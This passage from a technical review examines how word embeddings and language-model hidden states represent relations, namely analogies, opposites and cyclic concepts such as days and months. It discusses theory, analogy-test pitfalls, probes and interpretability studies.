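Opposites show that these three conditions are not sufficient. Shifted PMI is the same in either order, so the pairs *hot*/*cold* and *cold*/*hot* satisfy all three conditions even though no single offset fits both. The ratio condition excludes this case because reversing a pair inverts every ratio.

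The theorem also assumes that each word's context vector is a fixed positive multiple of its word vector. Allen and Hospedales object to assuming that the two vectors are equal, because a PMI table built from real text has negative eigenvalues, which a factorisation with equal vectors cannot produce. The same objection applies to positive multiples.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a reason for the ratios to match. In their model, each word has *d* attributes, each with two possible values, such as royal or not royal, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, sharing a value of attribute *k* multiplies how often two words co-occur by 1 + *s*ₖ, and differing in it multiplies this by 1 − *s*ₖ. If *s* is 0.8 for royalty and 0.5 for gender, and these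 are the only attributes, *king* and *queen*, which are both royal but differ in gender, co-occur 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 times as often as chance would predict.

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Going from *man* to *king* changes only the royalty term, by an amount that does not depend on gender. The ratio condition therefore holds exactly, and embeddings that factorise the PMI table are an affine function of the attributes. Without the logarithm, the table also contains patterns for products of attributes, which distort the parallelogram once the embeddings have enough dimensions to include them. Korchinski and colleagues found that taking the logarithm first also made analogies more accurate for embeddings of Wikipedia text.

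The basic model assumes that every combination of attributes exists as a word, which is clearly false. Korchinski and colleagues therefore simulated a vocabulary with 12 attributes, kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise. Dropping the other words removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, yet analogies remained highly accurate. They survive because each attribute affects the whole vocabulary, so its pattern in the table strengthens in proportion to the number of words, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number.

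The same argument explains why analogy accuracy fell only a little when Korchinski and colleagues set the Wikipedia co-occurrences of word pairs that exemplify a relation to zero. The offset from *king* to *queen* thus depends mostly on the other words that each appears with, and hardly at all on how often the two appear together. The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies.

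### What training keeps

Levy and Goldberg's formula describes the best solution when the vectors have enough dimensions, but not which approximation word2vec learns when they have too few. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found that the obvious candidate, the low-dimensional least-squares fit to the PMI table, solves only 8.4% of the standard analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec trained on the same Wikipedia text. PMI goes to minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur, so a least-squares fit uses much of its capacity on rare pairs.

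Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler approximation, which leads to a different table:

M(*w*, *c*) = [*p*(*w*, *c*) − *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)] / ½[*p*(*w*, *c*) + *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)]

This quantity is close to PMI when two words co-occur about as often as expected by chance, but it never falls below −2. The best low-dimensional fit to this table solves 66.3% of the analogies, almost as many as word2vec. Besides the simpler objective, the derivation assumes a particular weighting of word pairs, very small starting vectors, and training in infinitely small steps on the full data. It also uses the same vector for a word whether the word is the target or the context.

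Under these assumptions, the model learns the table's eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the strongest. Each eigenvector is a pattern of co-occurrence across the vocabulary, and the number of dimensions limits how many patterns the embeddings can hold. In Wikipedia, the first three patterns correspond to biography, government and geography.

Karkada and colleagues then compared the offsets of about 30 word pairs for each of several relations. For pairs such as *went*/*going*, the offsets behaved like a shared direction plus random noise, and most of the shared direction came from a few strong patterns. Patterns learned early in training added to the shared direction, while later ones added mainly noise. Relations with a higher ratio of signal to noise also had higher analogy scores. The offsets within a relation are therefore parallel only on average.

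### What this implies for opposites and cycles

*Hot*/*cold* and *tall*/*short* would share an offset only if every context word changed in frequency by the same factor from *hot* to *cold* as from *tall* to *short*. Opposites share most of their contexts, so most of these factors should be close to 1. The exceptions tend to be specific to one scale. *Ice* may be several times as common near *cold* as near *hot*, but there is no reason for the same to hold for *short* and *tall*. In Allen and Hospedales's terms, {*cold*, *tall*} would have to paraphrase {*hot*, *short*}, and a passage about a mountain might fit the first set much better than the second. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that "open is to closed as high is to low" is unlikely to hold because all four words have several meanings, which the counts mix together.

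In the attribute model, all pairs of opposites could differ only in one shared attribute, "high" or "low", or each scale could have its own attribute. Ishibashi and colleagues' results with a single mirror are evidence against the first possibility, in which one offset would lead from high to low on every scale. In the second, *hot*/*cold* and *tall*/*short* have offsets in different directions, so pairs from one scale are of little use for predicting the direction of another. The differences between opposites may also be hard to learn, because the strongest patterns in the text concern broad topics and the two ends of a scale usually share a topic.

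Cyclic relations, such as the order of the months, need a different model because they involve more than two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that how often two months co-occur in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them. January and March, for example, co-occur about as often as June and August. If this holds exactly, each row of the co-occurrence table is the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The two strongest waves place the months around a circle, so "next month" is a rotation by 30 degrees in that plane. The remaining waves add planes in which "next month" is a rotation by a multiple of 30 degrees, and one linear map can perform all these rotations together.

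The circle appeared in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of large language models. It remained in the word embeddings when Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months. The use of many other words, such as *ski* and *beach*, varies with the season, and the order of the months can be recovered from their co-occurrences with these words.

### Attention models

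These theories concern static embeddings, but researchers have begun extending them to transformers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of next-token training and again finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics.

In *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts*, Wibisono and Wang (2023) study models that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, as the transformer BERT does. They prove that a simplified model with one attention head is equivalent to word2vec's continuous bag-of-words method, except that it weights the context words by attention instead of averaging them equally.

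These variable weights make parallel offsets harder to guarantee. For bag-of-words, Wibisono and Wang adapt the paraphrase argument and obtain similar error terms. For attention, the argument weights each co-occurrence by the attention it receives, and it works only if these weighted counts stay about the same when target and context are swapped. Even then, the parallelogram appears in a transformed version of the embeddings. The embeddings themselves form one only under a further condition, which holds, for example, if all words receive about the same attention.

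Wibisono and Wang offer this as a partial explanation for BERT's modest results on analogies, where it did worse than GloVe on questions about meaning. But the comparison is weak evidence for the theory, because bag-of-words needs the weaker conditions and still had the lowest overall score of the three.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from a transformer's architecture instead of its training data. OV matrices and the final output matrix read the residual stream linearly. Suppose one of them reads a property with fixed weights **r**, so that it computes the number **r** · **h** from a hidden state **h**. Two contexts that express the same value of the property must give the same number, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to **r**. The property therefore has a direction that does not change with the context. This conclusion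 follows almost immediately from the assumption that a linear component can read the property, and it does not cover properties that only the nonlinear feed-forward layers can read.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear classifier trained on its hidden states reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the numbers formed a circle and the linear classifier also succeeded. A model with a nonlinear output can therefore learn linear structure, but it does not have to.

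Saurez and colleagues also predicted that a word's own hidden state would point in the direction of the property it names. In Llama 3 8B, an open language model, they compared the state for "France" with the states for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of categories, names matched descriptions of the same thing more closely than descriptions of other things in 86% to 98% of attention heads.

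To predict *cold* after "The opposite of hot is", a model needs a final hidden state that gives *cold* a high score through the same fixed output vector it uses for *cold* in any other sentence. This is true whether the model reached that state through an offset, a matrix or a nonlinear step, so we can't tell from the output vector how the model finds an opposite.

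## Analogy tests on static word embeddings

If the theories are right, word pairs that share a relation should have roughly parallel offsets in real embeddings. Researchers usually check this with the parallelogram rule, which answers "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?" with the word nearest to **c** + **b** − **a**, excluding the three words in the question. The answer must match the expected word exactly, so a synonym counts as a mistake.

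A static embedding is a table of vectors. The subtraction, the addition and the search for the nearest word are steps of the analogy test, not of the embedding. A high score can therefore show that the vectors are arranged regularly, but not that any language model finds a related word by adding an offset.

### Early scores

The word2vec test set of Mikolov and colleagues has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, in 14 categories. They made the questions by combining word pairs, so a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions.

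Scores rose quickly. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reproduces results from another early test, which had only grammar questions. Vectors from a recurrent neural network answered 39.6% correctly, compared with 16.5% for the best vectors from an older counting method. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot measured 74% accuracy on the full word2vec test set in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), using widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

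These averages give some relations far more weight than others. Two categories about capital cities make up 57% of the questions about meaning. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) also averaged over categories instead of questions, which lowered GloVe's score from 79.6% to 67.8% and word2vec's from 75.1% to 66.6%.

### The Bigger Analogy Test Set

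*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations, divided equally among four groups, with 50 word pairs per relation. BATS accepts any of several reasonable answers, so a dog can be classed as either a *mammal* or a *canine*. GloVe scored 80.4% on the word2vec test set but only 28.5% on BATS.

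Drozd and colleagues reported accuracy for each group:

| Group | Example | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (forms of one word) | *strong*/*stronger* | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Encyclopedic (facts about the world) | *Athens*/*Greece* | 31.5% | 26.5% |
| Derivation (new words from prefixes or suffixes) | *create*/*recreate* | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Lexical (relations between meanings) | *sofa*/*couch* | 10.9% | 9.1% |

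The lexical group includes two antonym relations. Gradable antonyms, such as *clean* and *dirty*, have degrees between them, while binary antonyms, such as *up* and *down*, do not. Gladkova and colleagues tested both on embeddings made by compressing co-occurrence counts, and varied how many words on each side of a target word counted as its context. The best scores were 19% for gradable antonyms and 33% for binary ones, both with three words on each side. With eight words on each side, the scores were 9% and 24%.

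Binary antonyms were the easiest of the ten lexical relations. This is more likely because antonyms are often close neighbours, which raises scores on this test, than because they share an offset. Exact synonyms, such as *sofa* and *couch*, are often close neighbours too, and their best score was also 19%, although no nonzero offset can represent a symmetric relation like synonymy in both directions.

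Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the parallelogram rule with people's judgments of how similar the relations in two word pairs are. They too found that the rule captures some relations better than others.

### The excluded words

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers can make a useless offset look successful. Suppose a vocabulary contains five words: *up* at (2, 9), *down* at (2.5, 9), *hot* at (10, 2), *cold* at (10, 3) and *soup* at (6, 6). For "*up* is to *down* as *hot* is to what?", the offset is (0.5, 0) and the result is (10.5, 2). This vector lies 10.8 degrees above the horizontal axis, while *hot* lies at 11.3 degrees, *cold* at 16.7 and *soup* at 45. The nearest word by angle is *hot*, but the test excludes it and returns the correct answer, *cold*, even though the offset turned the vector slightly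 away from *cold*.

The same offset also gives the correct answer in the other direction. Adding it to *cold* gives (10.5, 3), at 15.9 degrees. The nearest word is *cold*, which the test excludes, so it returns *hot*. Both answers are correct because *hot* and *cold* are neighbours and the test excludes the word to which the offset is added.

Real embeddings behave much like this example. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. Their accuracy under the usual rule averaged 60% across the 14 categories. When Linzen allowed the input words as answers, the nearest word was *c* in 93% of cases and *b* in another 5%.

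Nissim and colleagues found that allowing the input words as answers reduced the accuracy of the Google News vectors from 74% to 21%. In a variant of the test that multiplies and divides cosine similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, accuracy fell from 75% to 47%.

The rule against returning input words has also distorted research on social bias. Researchers often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence that embeddings contain gender stereotypes. But the usual code cannot return *doctor*, because that word is in the question. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words, the answer was *doctor*. They agree that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that analogy questions are a poor way to measure them.

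Sometimes the rule makes a correct answer impossible. Rogers and colleagues give the example "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?", where the answer is *white* again. BATS has several relations with this problem, including the colours of things and the languages of countries.

### How much the offset contributes

Linzen measured how much the offset helps by comparing the usual test with simpler methods. Returning the nearest neighbour of *c*, without using *a* or *b*, gave the right answer for 70% of plurals. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right for 45%. A high score in this category therefore mainly shows that a plural is close to its singular. Across all categories, however, the usual test was 36 percentage points more accurate than returning the nearest neighbour.

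Linzen also reversed the questions, asking for the singular instead of the plural, for example. If all the offsets in a relation were parallel, their reverses would be too, and accuracy should stay about the same. Instead, it fell by 11 points on average. For American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%, probably because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, even though each country has only one. The changes closely followed those for the nearest-neighbour method, which suggests they depended largely on how many other words were close to the answer.

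Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy on BATS fell as the distance between *c* and the right answer grew. With ready-made GloVe vectors, accuracy was 59% for inflection, 26% for encyclopedic relations and 8% for derivation. They suggest derivation is hard because a change such as *govern* to *government* also changes the part of speech, and therefore the contexts in which the word appears.

Rogers and colleagues took the frequent return of *c* as a sign that the offset is too small to matter. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed that this is wrong, because offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The problem is their direction. Let *d* be the right answer, **o** = **b** − **a** the offset that the test adds, and **p** = **d** − **c** the offset that it needs. Leaving lengths aside, the score of *d* is

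(**c** + **o**) · **d** = **c** · **d** + **o** · **p** + **o** · **c**

The first term measures how similar *c* and *d* are, and it was the largest of the three in word2vec. Only the second measures whether the two offsets agree. The third is the same for every possible answer.

The same algebra shows how closely the offsets must agree for *d* to beat *c*. If all word vectors have length 1, *d* beats *c* only when

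**o** · **p** > 1 − **c** · **d**

If the words in both pairs are equally similar, each offset has a squared length of 2(1 − **c** · **d**), so the angle between the offsets must be less than 60 degrees, which means a cosine above ½. Fournier and colleagues measured average cosines of only about 0.30 for inflection and 0.03 for lexical relations. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a long offset can move *c* far without bringing it close to any other word, so *c* usually remains the nearest.

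### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

An average cosine of 0.30 could still reflect a real regularity, since unrelated directions in such a space have a cosine of about zero. But offsets can also be similar just because all the countries lie in one region and all the capitals in another. Every offset from a country to a capital then points roughly the same way, including the one from *France* to *Beijing*. Such offsets separate countries from capitals without matching each country with its own capital.

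Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the true offsets in each relation with offsets from shuffled pairs, which keep the same words but match them wrongly. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets. A score of 1 means that the true offsets are always more parallel, and 0.5 means that there is no difference. For word2vec, the results on BATS were:

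| Group | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection therefore produces a regular direction, and derivation does so to a lesser extent, even though it scores very poorly on the standard test. For encyclopedic relations, most of the agreement between offsets remains after shuffling, so it mainly reflects the separation between classes such as countries and capitals. Lexical relations barely exceed chance.

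The pattern is similar in the other embeddings Fournier and colleagues tested. Numberbatch, which adds information from a database of general knowledge to the word vectors, had the best scores, with 0.924 for inflection but only 0.552 for lexical relations. The input embeddings of the transformer GPT-2, which are the vectors it looks up before its first layer, scored 0.651 for inflection and 0.508 for lexical relations.

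*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts this evidence that word vectors encode some relations as directions. But it argues that Allen and Hospedales's paraphrase theory does not explain scores on the standard analogy test, and that explaining them would be of little value because the test is a poor measure.

The lexical score is weak evidence about opposites in particular, because only two of the ten relations in that group are antonyms. Pairing consistency would also miss some regular arrangements of opposites. Suppose all pairs of opposites lay along one direction, but half were listed from high to low and half from low to high. About half of the cosines between true offsets would then be 1 and the rest −1. If the shuffled cosines were near zero, the score would be about 0.5, the same as if the pairs had no regularity.

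### Replacing the offset

The offset between two words also reflects peculiarities of those words. *Queen*, for instance, is also the name of a band, so the offset from *king* to *queen* captures more than gender. Drozd and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the offsets of many pairs, then tested the average on pairs they had left out. For word2vec vectors, accuracy on BATS rose from 61% to 70% for inflection and from 27% to 35% for encyclopedic relations, but only from 9.1% to 9.6% for lexical ones.

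The matrices that Ethayarajh fitted to imitate average offsets did about as well as the offsets. Across the 14 categories of the word2vec test set, the average offset found the right word for 78.2% of pairs, an unrestricted matrix for 79.8%, and a matrix limited to rotations and reflections for 76.1%. The differences were larger in some categories, such as cities and states, where the offset scored 93% and the restricted matrix 53%.

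A matrix can imitate an offset if some weighted sum of the coordinates is close to 1 for every word, because that sum can replace the constant extra coordinate described earlier. Ethayarajh's results show that several kinds of map fit the same stored vectors about equally well. They therefore don't establish that these relations are rotations rather than offsets, and we cannot determine from the vectors alone which kind of map a model uses.

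Drozd and colleagues got much better results without any offset. Their method, LRCos, rephrases the question "what is related to *France* as *Tokyo* is to *Japan*?" as "which word is a capital and is most similar to *France*?" It trains a linear classifier on the examples to recognise capitals, then multiplies each word's probability of being a capital by its similarity to *France* and returns the word with the highest product.

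For word2vec vectors, LRCos raised accuracy from 11% with a single offset to 46% on derivation, and from 61% to 87% on inflection. A low score with offsets therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack the information. LRCos requires only that a linear classifier can identify the answer's class and that the right answer is close to the question word, so the offsets between individual pairs don't have to be parallel.

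Accuracy on lexical relations rose only from 9% to 15%. Drozd and colleagues suggest that relations such as synonymy gain less because their answers do not form a clear class. Opposites pose the same difficulty, because a list that pairs *hot* with *cold* and *cold* with *hot* uses the same words as questions and answers.

### Distinguishing opposites from synonyms

Since offsets cannot represent a symmetric relation in both directions, some researchers train nonlinear networks to find opposites in static embeddings. In 2019, Ali and colleagues used small neural networks to compute an antonym vector and a synonym vector for each word from existing embeddings. A classifier used the similarities between these vectors to decide whether two words were antonyms or synonyms. It compared the antonym vector of each word with the synonym vector of the other and kept the higher similarity, so the order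 of the words did not matter.

The data contained about equal numbers of antonyms and synonyms. Ali and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted antonyms that are correct) with the share of true antonyms that the classifier finds. Calling every pair antonyms would give an F1 of 0.67. With GloVe vectors, the method scored 0.88 for adjectives, 0.89 for verbs and 0.84 for nouns. A simpler classifier that used the original vectors' difference and similarity scored between 0.63 and 0.66. Its precision was 0.63 to 0.70, which is slightly better than guessing.

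These results overstate how well the method would work on new words. When Ali and colleagues replaced the GloVe vectors with random ones, which contain no information about meaning, the method still scored 0.70 for adjectives and 0.77 for verbs. Negative prefixes explain some of that performance, because the classifier also checked for them. Many test words had also appeared in training, so the network could learn how individual words tended to pair.

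*Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (Ali, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of the method on words that had not appeared in training. ICE-NET also combines each word's vectors with those of its probable synonyms. It scored 0.91 for adjectives, 0.92 for verbs and 0.88 for nouns when training and test pairs could share words, but 0.82, 0.76 and 0.79 when they could not. Static embeddings thus contain some information about opposition that applies to new words, but part of the higher scores came from words seen in training.

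Deciding whether two words are opposites is also easier than producing the opposite of one word. Ali and colleagues' 2019 paper lists the nearest neighbours of *large*. In GloVe, the nearest are *small*, *larger*, *smaller* and *huge*, in that order, so opposites and synonyms are mixed. The trained synonym vectors rank *immense* and *gigantic* at the top, but the trained antonym vectors rank *small* only fourth, after *slender*, *thin* and *lightweight*.

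## The geometry of opposites and cycles inside language models

A transformer's hidden state for *hot* depends on the layer and the surrounding text, so researchers must choose both before comparing words. The hidden state also mixes the word's meaning with its spelling and context, which can obscure a regular geometric arrangement of meanings.

### Parallelograms in hidden states

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the parallelogram rule in Llama-2-7b, an open language model. They put every word in a task after the same phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece", and took the hidden state at the word's last token. They then checked whether *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* was closest to *Beijing*. They kept the question's own words among the candidate answers, which makes the test harder than the usual one,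 but they only considered words from the same task, which makes it easier.

On analogies like this one, raw hidden states gave the right answer 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when Feucht and colleagues first multiplied the states by a matrix they call the concept lens. This lens is the sum of the OV weight matrices of 80 concept induction heads, which are attention heads that copy the meaning of an earlier word. A token lens, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes in spelling such as *code* to *coding*. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as *search* and *searches*.

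A lens helps by shrinking irrelevant differences. Let **e** be the difference between two offsets, (**a** − **b**) − (**a**′ − **b**′). A lens L turns this into L**e**, which is small if **e** lies mostly in directions that L shrinks. Shrinking all directions equally would not help, because the nearest word would stay the same. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 directions did not harm accuracy, so the parallelograms occupy a small part of the hidden state.

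Feucht and colleagues did not expect the rule to work for opposites, because the same offset cannot lead from each word to the other. But the word2vec list always puts the negated word second, so a low score on that list would need another explanation, such as the offset varying from pair to pair.

### Similarity and probes for opposites

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared two ways of looking for opposites in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. One was cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Beyond the embedding layer, it hardly distinguished antonyms from synonyms in any of the models, because nearly all words had similar hidden states.

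The other was a probe, a classifier trained on hidden states. Diera and Scherp put 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, into sentences such as "The word *hot* relates to *cold*". They trained a linear probe to classify each pair from the average hidden state of its sentence. With five classes, random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. No word appeared in both training and test pairs.

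| Accuracy at the best layer | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| More general word (*dog*/*animal*) | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| More specific word (*dog*/*beagle*) | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Unrelated words | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Both results can be true because cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest coordinates, while a probe can learn to read a small one. Suppose *hot* is (100, 1), *warm* is (100, 0.5) and *cold* is (100, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.9998 for *hot* and *cold* and 0.99999 for *hot* and *warm*, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates *cold* from the other two. Such small differences can affect a model's output. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied words with several senses in three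 models. In late layers, the hidden states for different senses became more similar again, while the model's predictions differed most. Swapping hidden states between texts showed that the remaining differences determined the output.

The two methods also had different inputs. For cosine similarity, Diera and Scherp gave the model words without the sentences. The probe used hidden states from sentences that contained both words, so attention could already have compared them. A linear probe cannot make that comparison itself. If the average hidden state simply combined two separate word vectors, the probe's score for a pair would be the sum of one number for each word and a constant. The scores for *hot*/*cold* and *tall*/*short* would then add up to the same total as those for *hot*/*short* and *tall*/*cold*, because the same four words appear in both. The probe therefore could not put both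 pairs of opposites above a threshold and both mismatched pairs below it.

A probe that recognises opposites must therefore rely on a comparison the model has already made, or on clues in single words, such as the prefix *un-*. Testing on new words does not rule out such clues, and neither do the unrelated pairs, which were random words rather than mismatched antonyms. The 98% score shows that a linear probe can detect opposition when a text names both words, but not that the hidden state of *hot* alone identifies *cold*.

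Diera and Scherp also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, to change the hidden states. When they added the dictionary vectors most associated with antonyms to Llama's states for unrelated pairs, the share of pairs that the probe classed as antonyms rose by 79 percentage points. They did not measure the effect on Llama's next word, so the result does not show that Llama uses those vectors to produce opposites.

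Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took the two words from different sentences, so the model could not compare them. Their probe compares the words' hidden states, **w** and **v**, by computing **w**ᵀW**v**, a sum of products of their coordinates with learned weights. If *hot* is 1 and *cold* is −1 on some coordinate, a negative weight on the product gives a positive term for opposites and a negative term for two words on the same side.

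Cao and colleagues also swapped the words in each pair. After the swap, a correct probe should still classify antonyms as antonyms, but should change "more general" to "more specific". The hidden states reflected this behavior only moderately for one-way relations, and less well for antonymy and synonymy. This is weak evidence about opposites in general, because the study covered only nouns and had 137 antonym pairs, compared with more than 3,500 pairs of a word and a more general one.

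### Differences between opposites

Some classifiers take the difference between two word vectors as input, but a linear one cannot recognise symmetric relations this way. Suppose it labels a pair with difference **d** as antonyms when **u** · **d** + *k* is positive, and as synonyms when it is negative. Reversing the pair changes **d** to −**d**. To label an antonym pair correctly in both orders, the classifier needs **u** · **d** + *k* and −**u** · **d** + *k* to both be positive, so their sum, 2*k*, must be positive. For a synonym pair, the same reasoning requires *k* to be negative, so no such classifier can label even one antonym pair and one synonym pair correctly in both orders.

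The results in Luisto (2026), *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, fit this argument. Luisto tested word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input embeddings and two OpenAI text-embedding models, not hidden states from the middle of a language model. On pairs of words that did not appear in training, a linear classifier was right 47% to 52% of the time, while a small neural network was right 64% to 85% of the time. The differences between word vectors therefore contain information about opposition, but not in a form that a linear classifier can use.

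Luisto's main finding comes from a plot made with UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping near neighbours together where possible. Luisto plotted the differences for antonym pairs, synonym pairs and the same words paired at random. The points formed a swirl, with true pairs mostly separate from random ones. A small network given positions in the plot distinguished antonyms from synonyms with 85% to 97% accuracy, but UMAP had arranged the test pairs together with the training pairs, so these scores are not comparable with those from ordinary tests.

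UMAP can distort longer distances, so the swirl, like other bends and gaps in its plots, may have no direct counterpart in the original vectors. The swirl disappeared when Luisto used a linear projection, or set UMAP to compare the difference vectors by angle instead of distance. Angles ignore length, so the swirl may partly reflect how far apart the two words in each pair are.

### Reversing negation

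In logic, negating a statement twice restores its original truth value, so negation is an involution. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, looked for such an operation in the hidden states of verbs in a large version of BERT. They used about 15,000 sentence pairs, such as "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car", to train two nonlinear networks. The Negator turns a verb's affirmative state into its negated one, and the Affirmator does the reverse. They tested both networks on verbs not seen in training.

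A probe trained on unaltered hidden states classified 99.9% of the Negator's outputs as negated and 99.9% of the Affirmator's as affirmative. The outputs matched the real states less accurately. The Negator's output has a cosine similarity of only 0.79 to the verb's real negated state, while the verb's state without *not* has an average similarity of 0.96 to it, so by this measure leaving the verb unchanged would have come closer.

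Neither operator can replace the other. When Kletz and colleagues applied the Negator to a verb that was already negated, the probe still classed the result as negated in 99.9% of cases, whereas an involution would have made it affirmative. They describe the two operators as approximate inverses, which makes the operators similar to the offsets **v** and −**v**.

Applying the Negator repeatedly also damages other information. Five applications changed BERT's most likely word for "A beagle is not a type of ___" from *dog* to *person*, but they also changed its most likely word for "Birds cannot ___" from *fly* to *property*.

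The training method helps explain why the Negator is not an involution. The Negator never received a negated verb as input during training, so it was not trained to remove negation. A network trained in both directions might learn a single operation that both adds and removes negation. The information it would need is available, since the probe classified unaltered verbs as negated or not negated with about 96% accuracy.

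### Circles of days and months

A rotation can carry out a cyclic relation if the words lie in order around a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without specifying days or months in advance. An autoencoder can learn many dictionary vectors that point to different parts of a circle, which lets it use fewer at a time. Two vectors would be enough to span the circle's plane, but most points on the circle would then need both.

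These vectors are similar to one another, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the hidden states from each group's vectors alone and plotted the result along its principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. They also scored each plot by how hard it was to split into two independent features, or into features that never occur together.

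In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order, in one of the 1,000 groups. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by this score, respectively. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples.

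Karkada and colleagues showed that the regular co-occurrence of months can explain why they form a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. The same reasoning can be applied to swapping every word with its opposite. Suppose *hot* and *tall* co-occurred as often, relative to chance, as *cold* and *short*, and the same held throughout a list of opposites. Each principal component would then either stay the same or change sign under the swap, so a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries of 1 and −1 would map every word in the list to its opposite. The near-symmetry of months in real text is not evidence that opposites are also nearly symmetric.

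### The space between the days

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's hidden state for *Monday* towards *Sunday*, and "very late" shifted it towards *Tuesday*. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the model's representations of the days in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving a hidden state along the curve from one day to another made the model's answer pass through the days between, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours.

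Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smooth change depends on intervening close to the output. When they moved the state along a similar curve in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. The days therefore behave more like seven separate points than a continuous dial, and a rotation that represents "next day" needs only those points.

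Ordinary text creates a different difficulty for rotations. Gupta and colleagues took web page excerpts ending in the name of a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text moved all seven states by roughly the same vector, **t**, and mostly preserved their arrangement. An offset **v** works equally well after such a shift, because (**x** + **t**) + **v** = (**x** + **v**) + **t**. But if **t** lies in the plane of the circle, a rotation of one seventh of a turn about a fixed centre misses the next day by about 0.87 times the length of **t**. A model that used rotations would have to correct for the shift.

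### Whether models use the circles

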